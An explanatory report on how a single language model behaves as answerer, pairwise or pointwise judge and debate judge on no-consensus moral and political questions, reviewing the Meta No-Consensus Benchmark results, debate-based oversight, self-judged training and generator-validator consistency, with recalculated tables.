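# One language model as answerer, debater and judge of contested moral and political questions

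## The three roles and why one model fills them all

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one as an answerer, by typing a question and getting a reply. Developers and researchers also use these models in two less visible roles. As a judge, a model reads answers or arguments and scores them or picks a winner. As a debater, it argues one assigned side of a question before a judge. Switching roles takes only new instructions, so a researcher can fill all three with copies of one model. The main attraction is cost, because using copies of the model avoids paying human raters.

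When a question has a known answer, anyone can check how well the copies did. Contested moral and political questions have no agreed answer to check against, and developers use model judges for those too.

### One question in every role

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) shows OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role on the question "Should people become vegetarian?" As answerer, GPT-4o listed health, the environment and animal welfare on one side, and nutrition, culture and cost on the other. It concluded that the decision is personal.

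The researchers then had another copy of GPT-4o write a case of up to 100 words for each side. The Yes text cited the American Dietetic Association and a United Nations figure for livestock emissions. The No text mentioned vitamin B12, sustainable farming and the cultural value of meat without citing anyone. Another copy acted as critic to keep each text from conceding the point to the other side.

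In pairwise judging, the judge sees both texts together and picks the better one or declares a tie. GPT-4o judged the pair three times and picked Yes each time, giving broader coverage and better sources as its main reasons. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one text at a time and scores it, here from 1 to 10. The Yes text got 8, 8 and 8, and the No text got 7, 7 and 8. To compare the two methods, the researchers give a side 1 for each round it wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then take the average. The Yes side therefore gets 1.0 from the pairwise judge and about 0.83 from the pointwise judge.

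The debate came last. Two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three rounds: an opening argument, a reply to the opponent and a closing argument. Each debater planned in private, and the judge, a third copy, read only the finished arguments. The judge also picked Yes and again mentioned authoritative sources.

So the model that called vegetarianism a personal decision sided with Yes each time it acted as judge. One transcript cannot show how common this is or why it happened. The judge may lean towards vegetarianism, or perhaps the Yes text was simply better written. Better writing would not fully rule out a bias in the model, since the same model wrote both texts and gave sources in only one of them. The instructions also asked the judge about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. These are qualities of a text, and someone who eats meat could rate the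 Yes text higher on all of them.

### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Debate between copies of a model began as a way to supervise AI systems. As these systems take on harder work, people find it harder to tell whether the results are right. Checking a solution in graduate-level physics takes a physicist, and checking a literature review takes days. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, credit the idea to Irving and colleagues, who proposed in 2018 that two copies of a strong model argue for rival answers before a human or a weaker, trusted model. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the judge has to follow a dispute, which should be easier than finding the flaws alone. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

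Arnesen and colleagues tested debate on reading-comprehension questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both had read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. When the researchers trained the debaters to win, rewarding each for the judge's confidence in its side, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They found no such gain from consultancy, in which they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, so the opponent seems to matter, at least for this task.

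Although the training needed no answer key, the researchers needed one to measure the 4 points, because they could count the judge's mistakes only if they knew which answer the story supported.

The vegetarian debate differs from this design in two ways. First, its judge was as capable as the debaters because it was a copy of them, with the same knowledge and presumably the same blind spots. Second, the researchers selected the question because people disagree about it, yet the judge's instructions were to choose the answer most likely to be correct, or a tie if both were equally correct or incorrect.

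### Where a model judges its own output in practice

Before 2022, developers who wanted a model to behave well relied largely on human feedback. People compared replies, and training rewarded the model for the kind they preferred. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, replaced part of that work in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles and used it to train an assistant to be relatively harmless without any human labels for harms. They wanted to use AI systems to help supervise others, and to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. The model first learns to critique and revise its own responses against the principles. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the kind of response that a model, rather than a person, picks as more harmless.

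Other groups soon built on the idea. Radharapu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024) as examples of training on rewards from model judges. Wu and colleagues extended work on self-rewarding models, in which a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. They added a step in which the model also judges its own judgments.

Companies now use these methods to build their main products. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document describing the values it wants the model to have. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses such principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the constitution to write training material for later versions, including rankings of possible responses.

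The Chinese company DeepSeek joined the roles more tightly in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses fixed rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. When a task is hard to verify, the network that produces the answers also evaluates them using written criteria, and training improves both skills together. The developers report that this requires only a small set of human annotations. A moral dilemma has no test case, so it would count as hard to verify.

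Research groups vary this setup. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge. The judge compares the model's outputs in pairs on a single criterion, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. An output that beats five of the other seven earns about 0.71. Freezing the judge keeps its standard from drifting as the answerer changes, but it also preserves any leaning the judge started with.

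*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers a case where the judge does change during training. A programming model compares two of its own attempts at a task, both of which have passed all the tests, and decides only which shows better working habits. The researchers compared its choices with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5, and found agreement of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with some decline late in training. That agreement is middling, but the code works whichever attempt the model prefers. When a model judges its own moral arguments, no comparable tests ensure a minimum quality for the argument it prefers.

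Companies also use model judges to evaluate finished products. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human raters, graded six models' replies, including its own, to 1,350 pairs of political prompts. Each pair covered one topic from opposing political perspectives.

### Questions without consensus

A no-consensus question has two defensible answers, and people split between them or researchers expect them to. The clearest way to find one is to count votes. Radharapu and colleagues took some of the dilemmas in their No-Consensus Benchmark from MoCa, a collection of short written scenarios, or vignettes, that each received 25 yes-or-no votes. In one vignette, a virus threatens to leave four patients paraplegic, and bone marrow from a fifth person could save them but would paralyse the donor. The researchers kept a vignette only if its more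 popular answer had at most 70% of the votes, or 17 of the 25. They kept 43 moral vignettes.

The 70% line is a simple stand-in for entropy, a measure of how evenly a vote splits. If a share p of people choose one answer, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It equals 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. For a 70 to 30 split it is about 0.88, so the rule includes some questions with a clear majority.

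The everyday conflicts come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster, for example, had disliked a Valentine's gift. The Scruples dataset collects such posts along with readers' judgments, and the researchers drew 100 posts with at least ten annotators each. Unlike the vignettes, these stories are told by one party to the quarrel.

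Political questions come from debate-topic sites such as procon.org, which set out arguments for and against a proposal. The 100 topics the researchers took from these sites have no vote counts, so the lack of consensus is an assumption, though usually a safe one. Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether a question belongs on the list. They give the example of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, which many readers would say has an answer.

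### What can be measured without an answer key

Suppose a model says that 17 × 24 is 398, a second copy argues for that answer, and a third copy rules in its favour. All three are wrong, and anyone with a calculator can show that the product is 408. If the judge rules on a thousand such problems, its accuracy is the share of its rulings that are correct, no matter who wrote the answers.

Researchers cannot check an answer to the vegetarian question the way they can check arithmetic with a calculator. A poll would not solve this, because it measures what people believe. If 60% of them said yes, it would not follow that a judge who always says yes is right 60% of the time. Moral questions may still have right answers. A philosopher who is certain that eating meat is wrong may be correct, but she cannot give researchers an answer key that the other side would accept.

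Four properties of a judge remain open to study, and they are easy to run together.

Consistency is the easiest to test, since it only requires more runs of the model. Researchers repeat the question, reword it or swap the order of the two texts. A verdict that changes when only the order changes is called a presentation flip, and it shows that something other than the content determined the verdict. GPT-4o's three pairwise verdicts on vegetarianism were perfectly consistent across repeated runs, which rules out random choice but little else.

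The neutrality rate is the share of questions on which the model takes neither side. An answerer is neutral when it gives a reply such as "both" or "debatable", a pairwise or debate judge when it declares a tie, and a pointwise judge when it gives two equal scores. A high rate is not always desirable. Radharapu and colleagues point out that the legality of drinking alcohol varies by country, and that developers in each country may well want a model to take the local position.

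Researchers can also compare a judge's verdicts with the distribution of human answers, if those answers have been counted. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in this form is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is the entropy of the average of the two distributions, minus the average of their entropies. If people split 60 to 40 on vegetarianism (an invented figure), a judge that picks Yes every time scores about 0.24. The pointwise result above, 0.83 to 0.17, scores about 0.05, which is much closer to the human split. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a public divided into two convinced camps from a judge that finds the arguments equal, so a judge that declares a tie every time counts as 50 to 50 and would score even closer.

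Validity is whether a verdict measures what its users want it to measure, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. A verdict for Yes might reflect a view about diet, a preference for citations or a fair assessment of two short essays, so a developer who wants one of these may be getting another. Consistent verdicts do not show which one the developer is getting. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), on self-judged moral training, reports that consistency under reordering can rise without any improvement in moral judgment.

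Agreement between judges has the same limit. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the reply pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most on Meta's Llama 4, and staff found that they were applying different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one of the replies sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

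## The same question put to one model in three roles

In July 2025, Radharapu and colleagues at Meta published a study that put about 900 questions, including whether people should become vegetarian, to five language models in every role. Models that stayed neutral as answerers mostly took sides as judges, whether they were judging two short arguments or a whole debate. Earlier research had found that models reply fairly neutrally to divisive questions, which had led people to expect the same neutrality from models that judge.

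This result holds up well for political topics, but for moral dilemmas it depends heavily on whether the answerer is offered a neutral option. The researchers had offered one, and GPT-4o was much less neutral when they left it out.

### The questions and the rules

The team's No-Consensus Benchmark consists of ten datasets in seven categories, with each category reflecting a different reason for disagreement. The 43 MoCa vignettes and 100 Reddit posts make up the moral dilemmas. The benchmark also includes 200 controversial questions, half from debate-topic sites and half from a dataset of questions on which web pages conflict. Another 200 concern social norms, such as whether it is rude to bite your nails in public.

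The rest are further from ethics. They cover personal taste (is live music more enjoyable than recorded music?), unsolved problems (are there parallel universes?), short stories with two possible explanations, and causation. In one causation story, Joe stops to help an injured person, so he is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, a drunk driver hits the car, and the model has to decide whether Joe caused the boy's injuries.

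Only four of the ten datasets include human votes. The team applied its 70% limit to three of them and kept the Reddit dataset's own setting for the fourth. For the other six, the disagreement is assumed or estimated. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the questions about taste, and the team checked that they were harmless and subjective.

The five models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B), and Mistral's 7B model. All date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

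As answerer, a model could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers told it that it could choose yes, no or something neutral such as "both" or "debatable". For the judging tasks, they followed the same steps as in the vegetarian example. They limited arguments to 100 words because model judges tend to reward length, and they set the same limit for each debate turn.

Model judges often favour a text because of its position, so the team put the Yes text first in half of the pairwise cases and second in the other half. In the debates, the judge ruled on every transcript twice, once in each order, and the team averaged the results.

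### The 43 moral vignettes

GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to 36 of the 43 MoCa vignettes (83.72%). As a pairwise judge, it ruled three times on each vignette and declared a tie in 50 of 129 verdicts (38.76%). As a pointwise judge, it gave the two sides equal scores in 44 of 129 cases (34.11%). In the debates, it declared a tie in 26 of 86 rulings (30.23%).

GPT-4o was neutral less than half as often in any judging task as when it answered directly. The differences between the judging tasks are much less meaningful, because with only 43 vignettes, a rate of around 30% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. These figures therefore don't show that debate makes GPT-4o more partisan than pairwise judging does.

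Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved differently on the same vignettes. As answerer, it was neutral in 39.53% of cases. As judge, it was neutral in 3.10% of cases when it saw both arguments together (pairwise), but gave them the same score in 59.69% when it scored them separately (pointwise). In the debates, it declared one tie in 86 rulings (1.16%). Someone could therefore present Claude as opinionated about these dilemmas by citing the debates, or as neutral by citing the pointwise scores.

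The Reddit posts (Scruples) and the political topics (Procon) show a similar pattern. The figures are neutrality rates in per cent.

| Role | GPT-4o, Scruples | GPT-4o, Procon | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Scruples | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Procon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer, neutral option offered | 73.00 | 94.00 | 79.00 | 90.00 |
| Pairwise judge | 10.67 | 18.33 | 26.33 | 1.33 |
| Pointwise judge | 37.67 | 22.67 | 85.67 | 18.33 |
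| Debate judge | 20.50 | 28.00 | 3.50 | 11.00 |

Neutrality falls most in pairwise judging for all five models. GPT-4o's neutrality rate, as a simple average over the ten datasets, is 72% as answerer and 11% as pairwise judge. Mistral 7B's rate falls from 88% to 13%. The two Llama models have rates of 61% and 69% as answerers, but declare a tie less than 1% of the time as pairwise judges.

Results on the other judging tasks are less uniform than Radharapu and colleagues suggest when they write that models are much more likely "across the board" to take a stance as judges of either kind or in a debate. Claude's average is 61% both as answerer and as pointwise judge. Llama 3.1 8B changes little between answering (69%) and judging debates (62%), and on the Reddit posts it was more neutral as a debate judge (59.5%) than as an answerer (45.45%).

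### What happens when nobody offers a neutral option

In early trials with GPT-4o, the researchers asked questions without mentioning neutrality and found that the model often picked a side. They then offered a neutral choice in every role, to give the models the best chance of staying neutral and to avoid having to classify free-form replies. This design is reasonable for comparing roles under similar conditions, but the high rates of neutrality for answerers come from models that had just been told they could say "both".

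Most users don't include a "both" option in their questions, and none of the datasets with human votes gave annotators one. The table therefore shows the early trials beside the later results, again in per cent. The early trials cover only GPT-4o and nine of the ten datasets.

| Questions | Answerer, neutral option offered | Answerer, no option offered | Difference in points | Debate judge | Pairwise judge |
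|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | 97.0 | 89.0 | 8.0 | 62.5 | 22.3 |
| Procon | 94.0 | 78.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 18.3 |
| Social norms (Social Chemistry) | 78.0 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| Conflicting web evidence | 85.0 | 31.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 2.7 |
| Unsolved problems | 79.8 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| MoCa moral vignettes | 83.7 | 30.2 | 53.5 | 30.2 | 38.8 |
| Scruples | 73.0 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
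| Stories with two explanations | 26.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| MoCa causation vignettes | 21.8 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

Two of the differences in the published table are wrong, so this report recalculates the differences from the rates. The table gives 30.24 points instead of 53.49 for the moral vignettes, which understates one of the largest effects in the study, and 49.02 instead of 48.81 for the unsolved problems. The paper's table of judging results also appears to swap the rows for causation and Social Chemistry, because the percentages in each row fit only the number of questions in the other. The swap barely affects GPT-4o's pairwise rates, which are 2.00% and 2.14%.

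When GPT-4o answered without being offered a neutral option, it was neutral on 13 of the 43 moral vignettes (30.23%), the same rate as when it judged debates. On the Reddit posts, the two rates were 21% and 20.5%. So on moral dilemmas, GPT-4o was less neutral as a debate judge than as an answerer only when the answerer was offered a neutral option. The same is roughly true of social norms, conflicting web evidence and unsolved problems. On the causation vignettes and the stories with two explanations, GPT-4o was more neutral as a debate judge than as an answerer without that option.

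Procon is the important exception. As the answerer, GPT-4o stayed neutral on 78% of the political topics without encouragement, compared with 28% in debate and 18.33% in pairwise judging. Its neutrality also dropped on questions of taste. Developers have strong reasons to train models not to take sides in politics, and such training may well explain why the answerer needed no prompting. If so, the training didn't carry over to the judging tasks.

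Pairwise judging also does better on the test than debate does. Over the nine datasets, GPT-4o averages 38% neutrality as an answerer without the option, 32% as a debate judge and 11% as a pairwise judge. But on the moral vignettes the order is reversed, and the pairwise judge is slightly more neutral than the unprompted answerer (38.76% against 30.23%, a gap well within the margin of error).

This comparison is arguably unfair in the other direction, because the judges could call a tie while the answerer had no neutral choice. A complete experiment would also have run the judges without the tie. Still, the early trials undermine the idea that the model has a settled habit of neutrality that it abandons when it becomes a judge. GPT-4o had no such habit on moral dilemmas, since removing the neutral option from the instructions lowered its neutrality by more than 50 points, about as much as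 changing its role did.

The labels are also open to question, because the researchers had GPT-4o sort its own free-form replies into yes, no and neutral, and they report no comparison with human labels. A reply that sets out both sides at length and then leans slightly one way in the last sentence would be hard to classify. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, faced the same problem and had two judge models from different companies classify more than 20,000 free-form decisions on moral dilemmas. The judges agreed on 99.3% of them, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to a side, not which side it had taken. So the boundary around "neutral" is the least reliable part of such labels, and a neutrality rate depends on it.

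Still, errors at that boundary are unlikely to restore the original result. For GPT-4o's unprompted rate on the moral vignettes to return to 83.72%, 23 of the 43 labels would have to be wrong. Labeling errors are also unlikely to explain the fall on Procon, where 50 of the 100 labels would have to be wrong to erase the gap between answering and debate.

### Preferring an argument without taking its side

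In the pairwise task, the researchers asked the model which of two assistants had followed the user's instructions and answered the question better. The model could choose an answer without agreeing with its position, much as a teacher can give the better grade to an essay that argues against her own view of abortion. A tie meant that the two texts were about equally good, not that the question was open.

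A model can therefore answer "both" to a dilemma and then prefer the Yes text without contradicting itself. It might also answer "yes" confidently and still rate the two texts as equally well written.

Some of the sample arguments show how much a judge's verdict could depend on the texts themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a pair for the vignette about the bone-marrow donor. The No text is mostly about forcing a patient to undergo the procedure, although the vignette doesn't mention force. The Yes text calls the donor's paralysis a "temporary medical challenge", which also has no basis in the vignette. A judge told to consider accuracy has good reason to mark the Yes text down, whatever its view of sacrificing one person for four.

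Another sample concerns a Reddit commenter who called a man vain for filming himself giving sandwiches to homeless people. Claude had to write one text in favour of the commenter and one against. The text in favour says that the commenter "wrongly assumes" that filming a good deed cancels out the compassion behind it, and then defends the video. The critic copy was supposed to prevent this kind of concession. A judge that ruled against the commenter would be choosing the only text that argued its assigned side.

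The definitions of neutrality also differed. In one version of the instructions, the answerer could say "both" if it was undecided or saw merit in more than one viewpoint. The debate judge could declare a tie only if the two answers were equally correct or incorrect. A person who leans 60 to 40 towards yes and respects the arguments on the other side could honestly choose "both" as an answerer and yes as a debate judge. This stricter definition may explain part of the drop in neutrality, but the published results don't show how much.

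Debate judges had to consider which answer was correct, so their verdicts come closer to a stance on the question. GPT-4o still declared more ties in debate than in pairwise judging on nine of the ten datasets, all except the MoCa moral vignettes. Llama 3.1 8B's average tie rate rose from under 1% in pairwise judging to 62% in debate. One might expect the opposite if the role of judge made models opinionated. The debates also had more rounds and different instructions, so it isn't clear which change was responsible, but the size of the shift shows that Llama doesn't have a fixed level of neutrality as a judge.

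The experiment also never had the judge compare a one-sided text with a balanced one. When GPT-4o scored the Yes text on vegetarianism, it wrote in all three rounds that the text would be better with more attention to the other side, and it made similar criticisms of the No text. These comments suggest that a judge that picks a winner between two partisan texts might still give its highest marks to a reply that takes no side. This matters for training a model to give neutral answers, because ordinary replies to divisive questions are often balanced, and the developer would need to know how the judge scores them.

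### Equal scores and one-word answers

Some pointwise scores will match by accident, because the judge gives only whole-number marks and gave high ones to most of the arguments. If a judge ignored the content and gave every text a 7, 8 or 9 at random, its two scores would be equal one time in three and differ by about 0.9 points on average.

Four of the five models gave both sides equal scores between 29% and 38% of the time on average, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 61% of the time. The mean gap between the winning and losing sides was 1.13 points. Radharapu and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that the models can argue either side of a question equally well. That may be right, but a judge that can't tell good arguments from mediocre ones would produce the same gap. Random marking would also produce equal scores about a third of the time, so that rate isn't evidence of balance.

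The judges did use the bottom of the scale when answers contained no arguments. In another trial with GPT-4o, the team replaced the 100-word arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no" to test whether the judge favored one side when there was no argument to assess. On the political topics, 584 of the 600 pointwise scores were 1, the lowest possible. The judge's explanations had little to do with the position taken and were mostly about the answers being too short to be helpful.

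Pairwise judging of one-word answers ended in a tie on 98.33% of the political topics and 96.12% of the moral vignettes, compared with 18.33% and 38.76% for full arguments. The researchers concluded that one-word answers gave the judge too little to assess, and they used full arguments for the rest of the study.

If GPT-4o strongly preferred one side of these questions, that preference should show when it chooses between a bare "yes" and a bare "no". Two useless answers might tie however strong the preference was, but GPT-4o was willing to choose between bare answers on other datasets. It declared a tie only 7.33% of the time on the stories with two explanations, and 32.05% on the causation vignettes. A short answer may be more acceptable for those questions. Even so, the trial with bare answers suggests that on moral and political questions the arguments had a lot to do with the verdicts,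 and that the side alone usually wasn't enough to produce one.

This fits the researchers' report that the judges' explanations gave more weight to the quality of the reasoning and its presentation than to the position, and that the judges often declared a tie when both positions were well put. It fits less well with the researchers' claim that judges in these tasks have a strong bias towards a preferred stance.

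### Different debaters, same judge

The main evidence for that claim is an experiment that varied the debaters. Each of the five models judged debates by copies of itself and by each of the other models. If persuasive debaters could talk a judge into or out of a position, the results should depend on who was debating.

On average over the ten datasets, each judge's rate of ties hardly changed with the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of its rulings, GPT-4o in 33% to 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. Radharapu and colleagues infer that a model's stance is probably inherent rather than dependent on how persuasive the transcripts are. They connect this with other research in which models preferred their own writing.

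At least one large difference does not appear in the averages. On the MoCa moral vignettes, GPT-4o declared a tie in 13.95% of its rulings when the debaters were copies of Mistral 7B, 30.23% when they were copies of GPT-4o itself, and 48.84% when they were copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The samples are small, but a tie rate that varies by 35 points is hard to call stable.

More basically, a neutrality rate doesn't show which side won. Suppose a judge rules on ten dilemmas and declares three ties. Yes wins the other seven with one pair of debaters, and No wins them with another. The neutrality rate is 30% both times, although the judge has reversed all seven decisions. The ties might also fall on different dilemmas. To show that the judge kept its stance, the researchers would have to compare its verdicts question by question, but the published comparison covers only the share of ties.

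The swap wasn't a strong test of persuasion. It replaced both the Yes and No debaters with stronger models of equal ability, so neither side gained an advantage. A better test would give only one side a much more capable debater and see whether that side started to win.

On most of the datasets, how readily a judge declares a tie does seem to depend more on the judge than on the debaters. A developer who swaps one judge for another could therefore get far more or far fewer ties from the same debates. This finding concerns only the judge's threshold for calling a winner, which could stay the same while the winners changed.

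The researchers give some examples of how the judges leaned. In moral dilemmas, the models often argued from consequences, such as saving more lives. They tended to say no where the scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent. These patterns could reflect a stable stance, but they are impressions from reading transcripts, without counts of how often each side won and against which debaters.

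### When neutrality is the wrong target

The team claims only that neutrality is a reasonable aim for the ten datasets it chose, not that a model should always be neutral when people disagree. It gives the example of alcohol laws, and also accepts that a developer can have good reason to take a stand on a matter that divides people and legal systems.

Even that is debatable for some of them. The team mostly classified whole datasets as lacking consensus, which it concedes may be too coarse. A MoCa vignette can count as lacking consensus even when the vote is 17 to 8. A judge that sides with the 17 isn't obviously wrong, and one that declares a tie is treating a clear majority as an even split. The pointwise judges came closer to the human votes than the pairwise judges did, but this is partly to be expected with so many equal scores.

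If someone asks whether a country should change its immigration law, a balanced answer leaves them free to make up their own mind, and many people would want no more than that from a machine. But in the bone-marrow vignette, the patient either undergoes the procedure or doesn't, and the researchers told the models that these were the only two options and that they should not look for others. A neutral answer there might show proper humility about a hard case or might just avoid the decision, and the neutrality rate does not distinguish between the two.

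### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Huang, who tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, which are several generations newer than those in the Meta study. In one part of the study, Huang presented a dilemma with two possible courses of action and asked the models for a free-text answer on what they would do.

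They almost always chose. Both judge models found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and only 1% to 2% had none. GPT-4o took a side on about 70% of the MoCa moral vignettes when it had no neutral option. Huang asked for a decision, whereas the Meta team only put the question, and the dilemmas also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more decisive. The 97.5% figure does show that current models don't automatically stay neutral on moral questions, even when they can write whatever they like.

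*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "moral scaffolding" for how the structure of a task influences a model's verdict, and sometimes whether the model blames or excuses the person telling the story. On that view, part of what the Meta team measured as a change of role was a change of task. To separate the effects of role and task in current models, a researcher would have to keep the question and the neutral option the same in every role and record which side won each time.

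## Whether a model's moral verdict survives a change of wording, order or task

When GPT-4o calls vegetarianism a personal decision and then rules in its favour as a judge, both the role and the task have changed, and either could explain the difference. A simpler test keeps the role fixed and changes something that shouldn't matter much, such as the question's wording or the order of the options.

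Models usually give the same moral verdict when a prompt is repeated, and trivial edits to a story rarely change it. Verdicts change much more often when researchers retell the story from another point of view or require a different form of answer. Some of these changes are a fair reason for a different verdict. Others, such as writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", are not, and they can make a model appear to hold a moral opinion that it doesn't express when the question is asked another way.

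### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages. They could test how well it agrees with itself in four ways:

- Repeated runs: ask the identical question ten times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answer might be "wrong" eight times and "acceptable" twice.
- Paraphrase: ask whether people do wrong when they look through the messages on a partner's phone.
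- Reversed order: offer "acceptable or wrong" in place of "wrong or acceptable". A model that picks the first option both times has produced a presentation flip.
- Change of task: ask for an answer, then show the model that answer and ask whether it is correct.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Huang had models rate the same courses of action under 24 differently worded prompts. In a typical model setup, random variation between runs accounted for only about 10% of the variation from prompt to prompt, and the wording accounted for the rest. A researcher who reruns one prompt many times may therefore miss most of a model's instability.

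### When a model checks its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce generator-validator consistency. The same model is the generator when it answers a question and the validator when it checks the answer. In its simplest form, the measure is how often the model accepts its own answer when asked to check it.

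If a model answers ten sums and accepts eight of its answers when it checks them, its consistency is 80%. But a model could score 100% by calling every answer correct, so Li and colleagues treat this version as naive. They instead choose at random whether to ask the model for a correct or an incorrect answer to each question. The model is consistent when it accepts the answers it gave as correct and rejects those it gave as incorrect.

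Suppose the model meant to answer five of the ten sums correctly and five incorrectly. It then accepts four of the five intended right answers and rejects three of the five intended wrong ones, so it scores 7 out of 10. The model that accepts everything now scores only 5 out of 10, the same as guessing. Where the checker has to choose between two texts, the researchers randomise the order of the two instead, so always choosing the first also scores about half.

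Neither version needs an answer key, so a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer and then approves it still counts as consistent.

In tests from June 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 79% on average, GPT-4 76% and the much smaller Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia but only 52% on the task closest to politics, in which the model had to write as a persona whose beliefs clashed with the assigned topic. In the published example, an advocate of gun control has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The text calls the right to bear arms critical, and the checker attributes it to a supporter of the amendment. The checker seems to be right, because the writer didn't keep to the persona, but a low score alone doesn't show which of the two roles failed.

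These models are long out of date, but one result still matters for anyone who uses self-agreement as a training target. The researchers trained Alpaca-30B on the pairs in which its answers and checks agreed. On trivia, its consistency rose from 80% to 96%, while its share of correct answers rose by about one percentage point. Other tasks improved more, but a large gain in consistency doesn't guarantee a similar gain in accuracy.

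### What a contradiction shows

If a model answers that eating meat is permissible and then, as checker, marks that answer incorrect, its two verdicts seem to conflict. The test can't show which one to give up, because there is no agreed answer to check them against, as there is when a model says that 7 + 8 = 15 and then denies it.

The two answers may not contradict each other, because the first prompt was a request for a view and the second was a question about whether that view was the correct answer. A person could honestly say that eating meat is fine and still hesitate to mark "fine" as correct on an exam, because she knows that thoughtful people disagree.

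Something similar happens with factual questions that have several right answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good checker should accept both, but a good answerer will mention helium far more often because people do. The probability that a model produces an answer therefore depends on both how correct the answer is and how common it is.

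To separate the two, the researchers also measure how likely the model is to produce the same answer when asked for a wrong one. They then score the answer as

s = log P(answer, when asked for a right one) − log P(answer, when asked for a wrong one).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. It answers "oganesson" 0.1% and 0.001% of the time. Both answers are 100 times as likely under the first request, so they get the same score, and the answerer's results no longer seem to conflict with those of a checker that accepts both.

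The derivation behind this correction assumes that every answer is unambiguously valid or invalid, which is hard to apply to questions without a consensus. On vegetarianism, for example, a model that always answers "yes" but also accepts "no" is consistent if both answers are valid and inconsistent if only one is. People who disagree about vegetarianism may well also disagree about whether both answers are valid, and the formula cannot determine that.

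### Controversial topics and ordinary ones

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured only how much a model's answers changed, so they did not need valid answers. They had GPT-4 write and translate about 8,000 questions on topics that it labelled controversial, such as euthanasia, or uncontroversial, such as national parks. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, across different questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and written replies, and across up to four languages. For comparison, 165 people answered some of the American questions.

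Their score is the average distance between each answer in a set and the set's centre, with distance based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time, and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between support and opposition.

The larger models were fairly consistent by this measure. Across different questions on the same controversial topic, the human participants averaged 0.29 and Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Llama 3's scores ranged from about 0.4 on euthanasia to 0 on women's rights, and the people's scores varied in much the same way. The base version of Llama 3, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, averaged 0.12. Its scores varied less between topics, with about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights. The researchers couldn't tell what in the later training caused the difference, because the training data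 were not public.

Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent.

These comparisons may make people look less consistent than they are. The researchers recorded each person's answer as a single choice, but for most models they used the probabilities assigned to the options. If a model's support moves from 60% to 40%, that counts as a small change, while a person whose leanings are just as weak and who answers yes once and no once counts as having changed completely.

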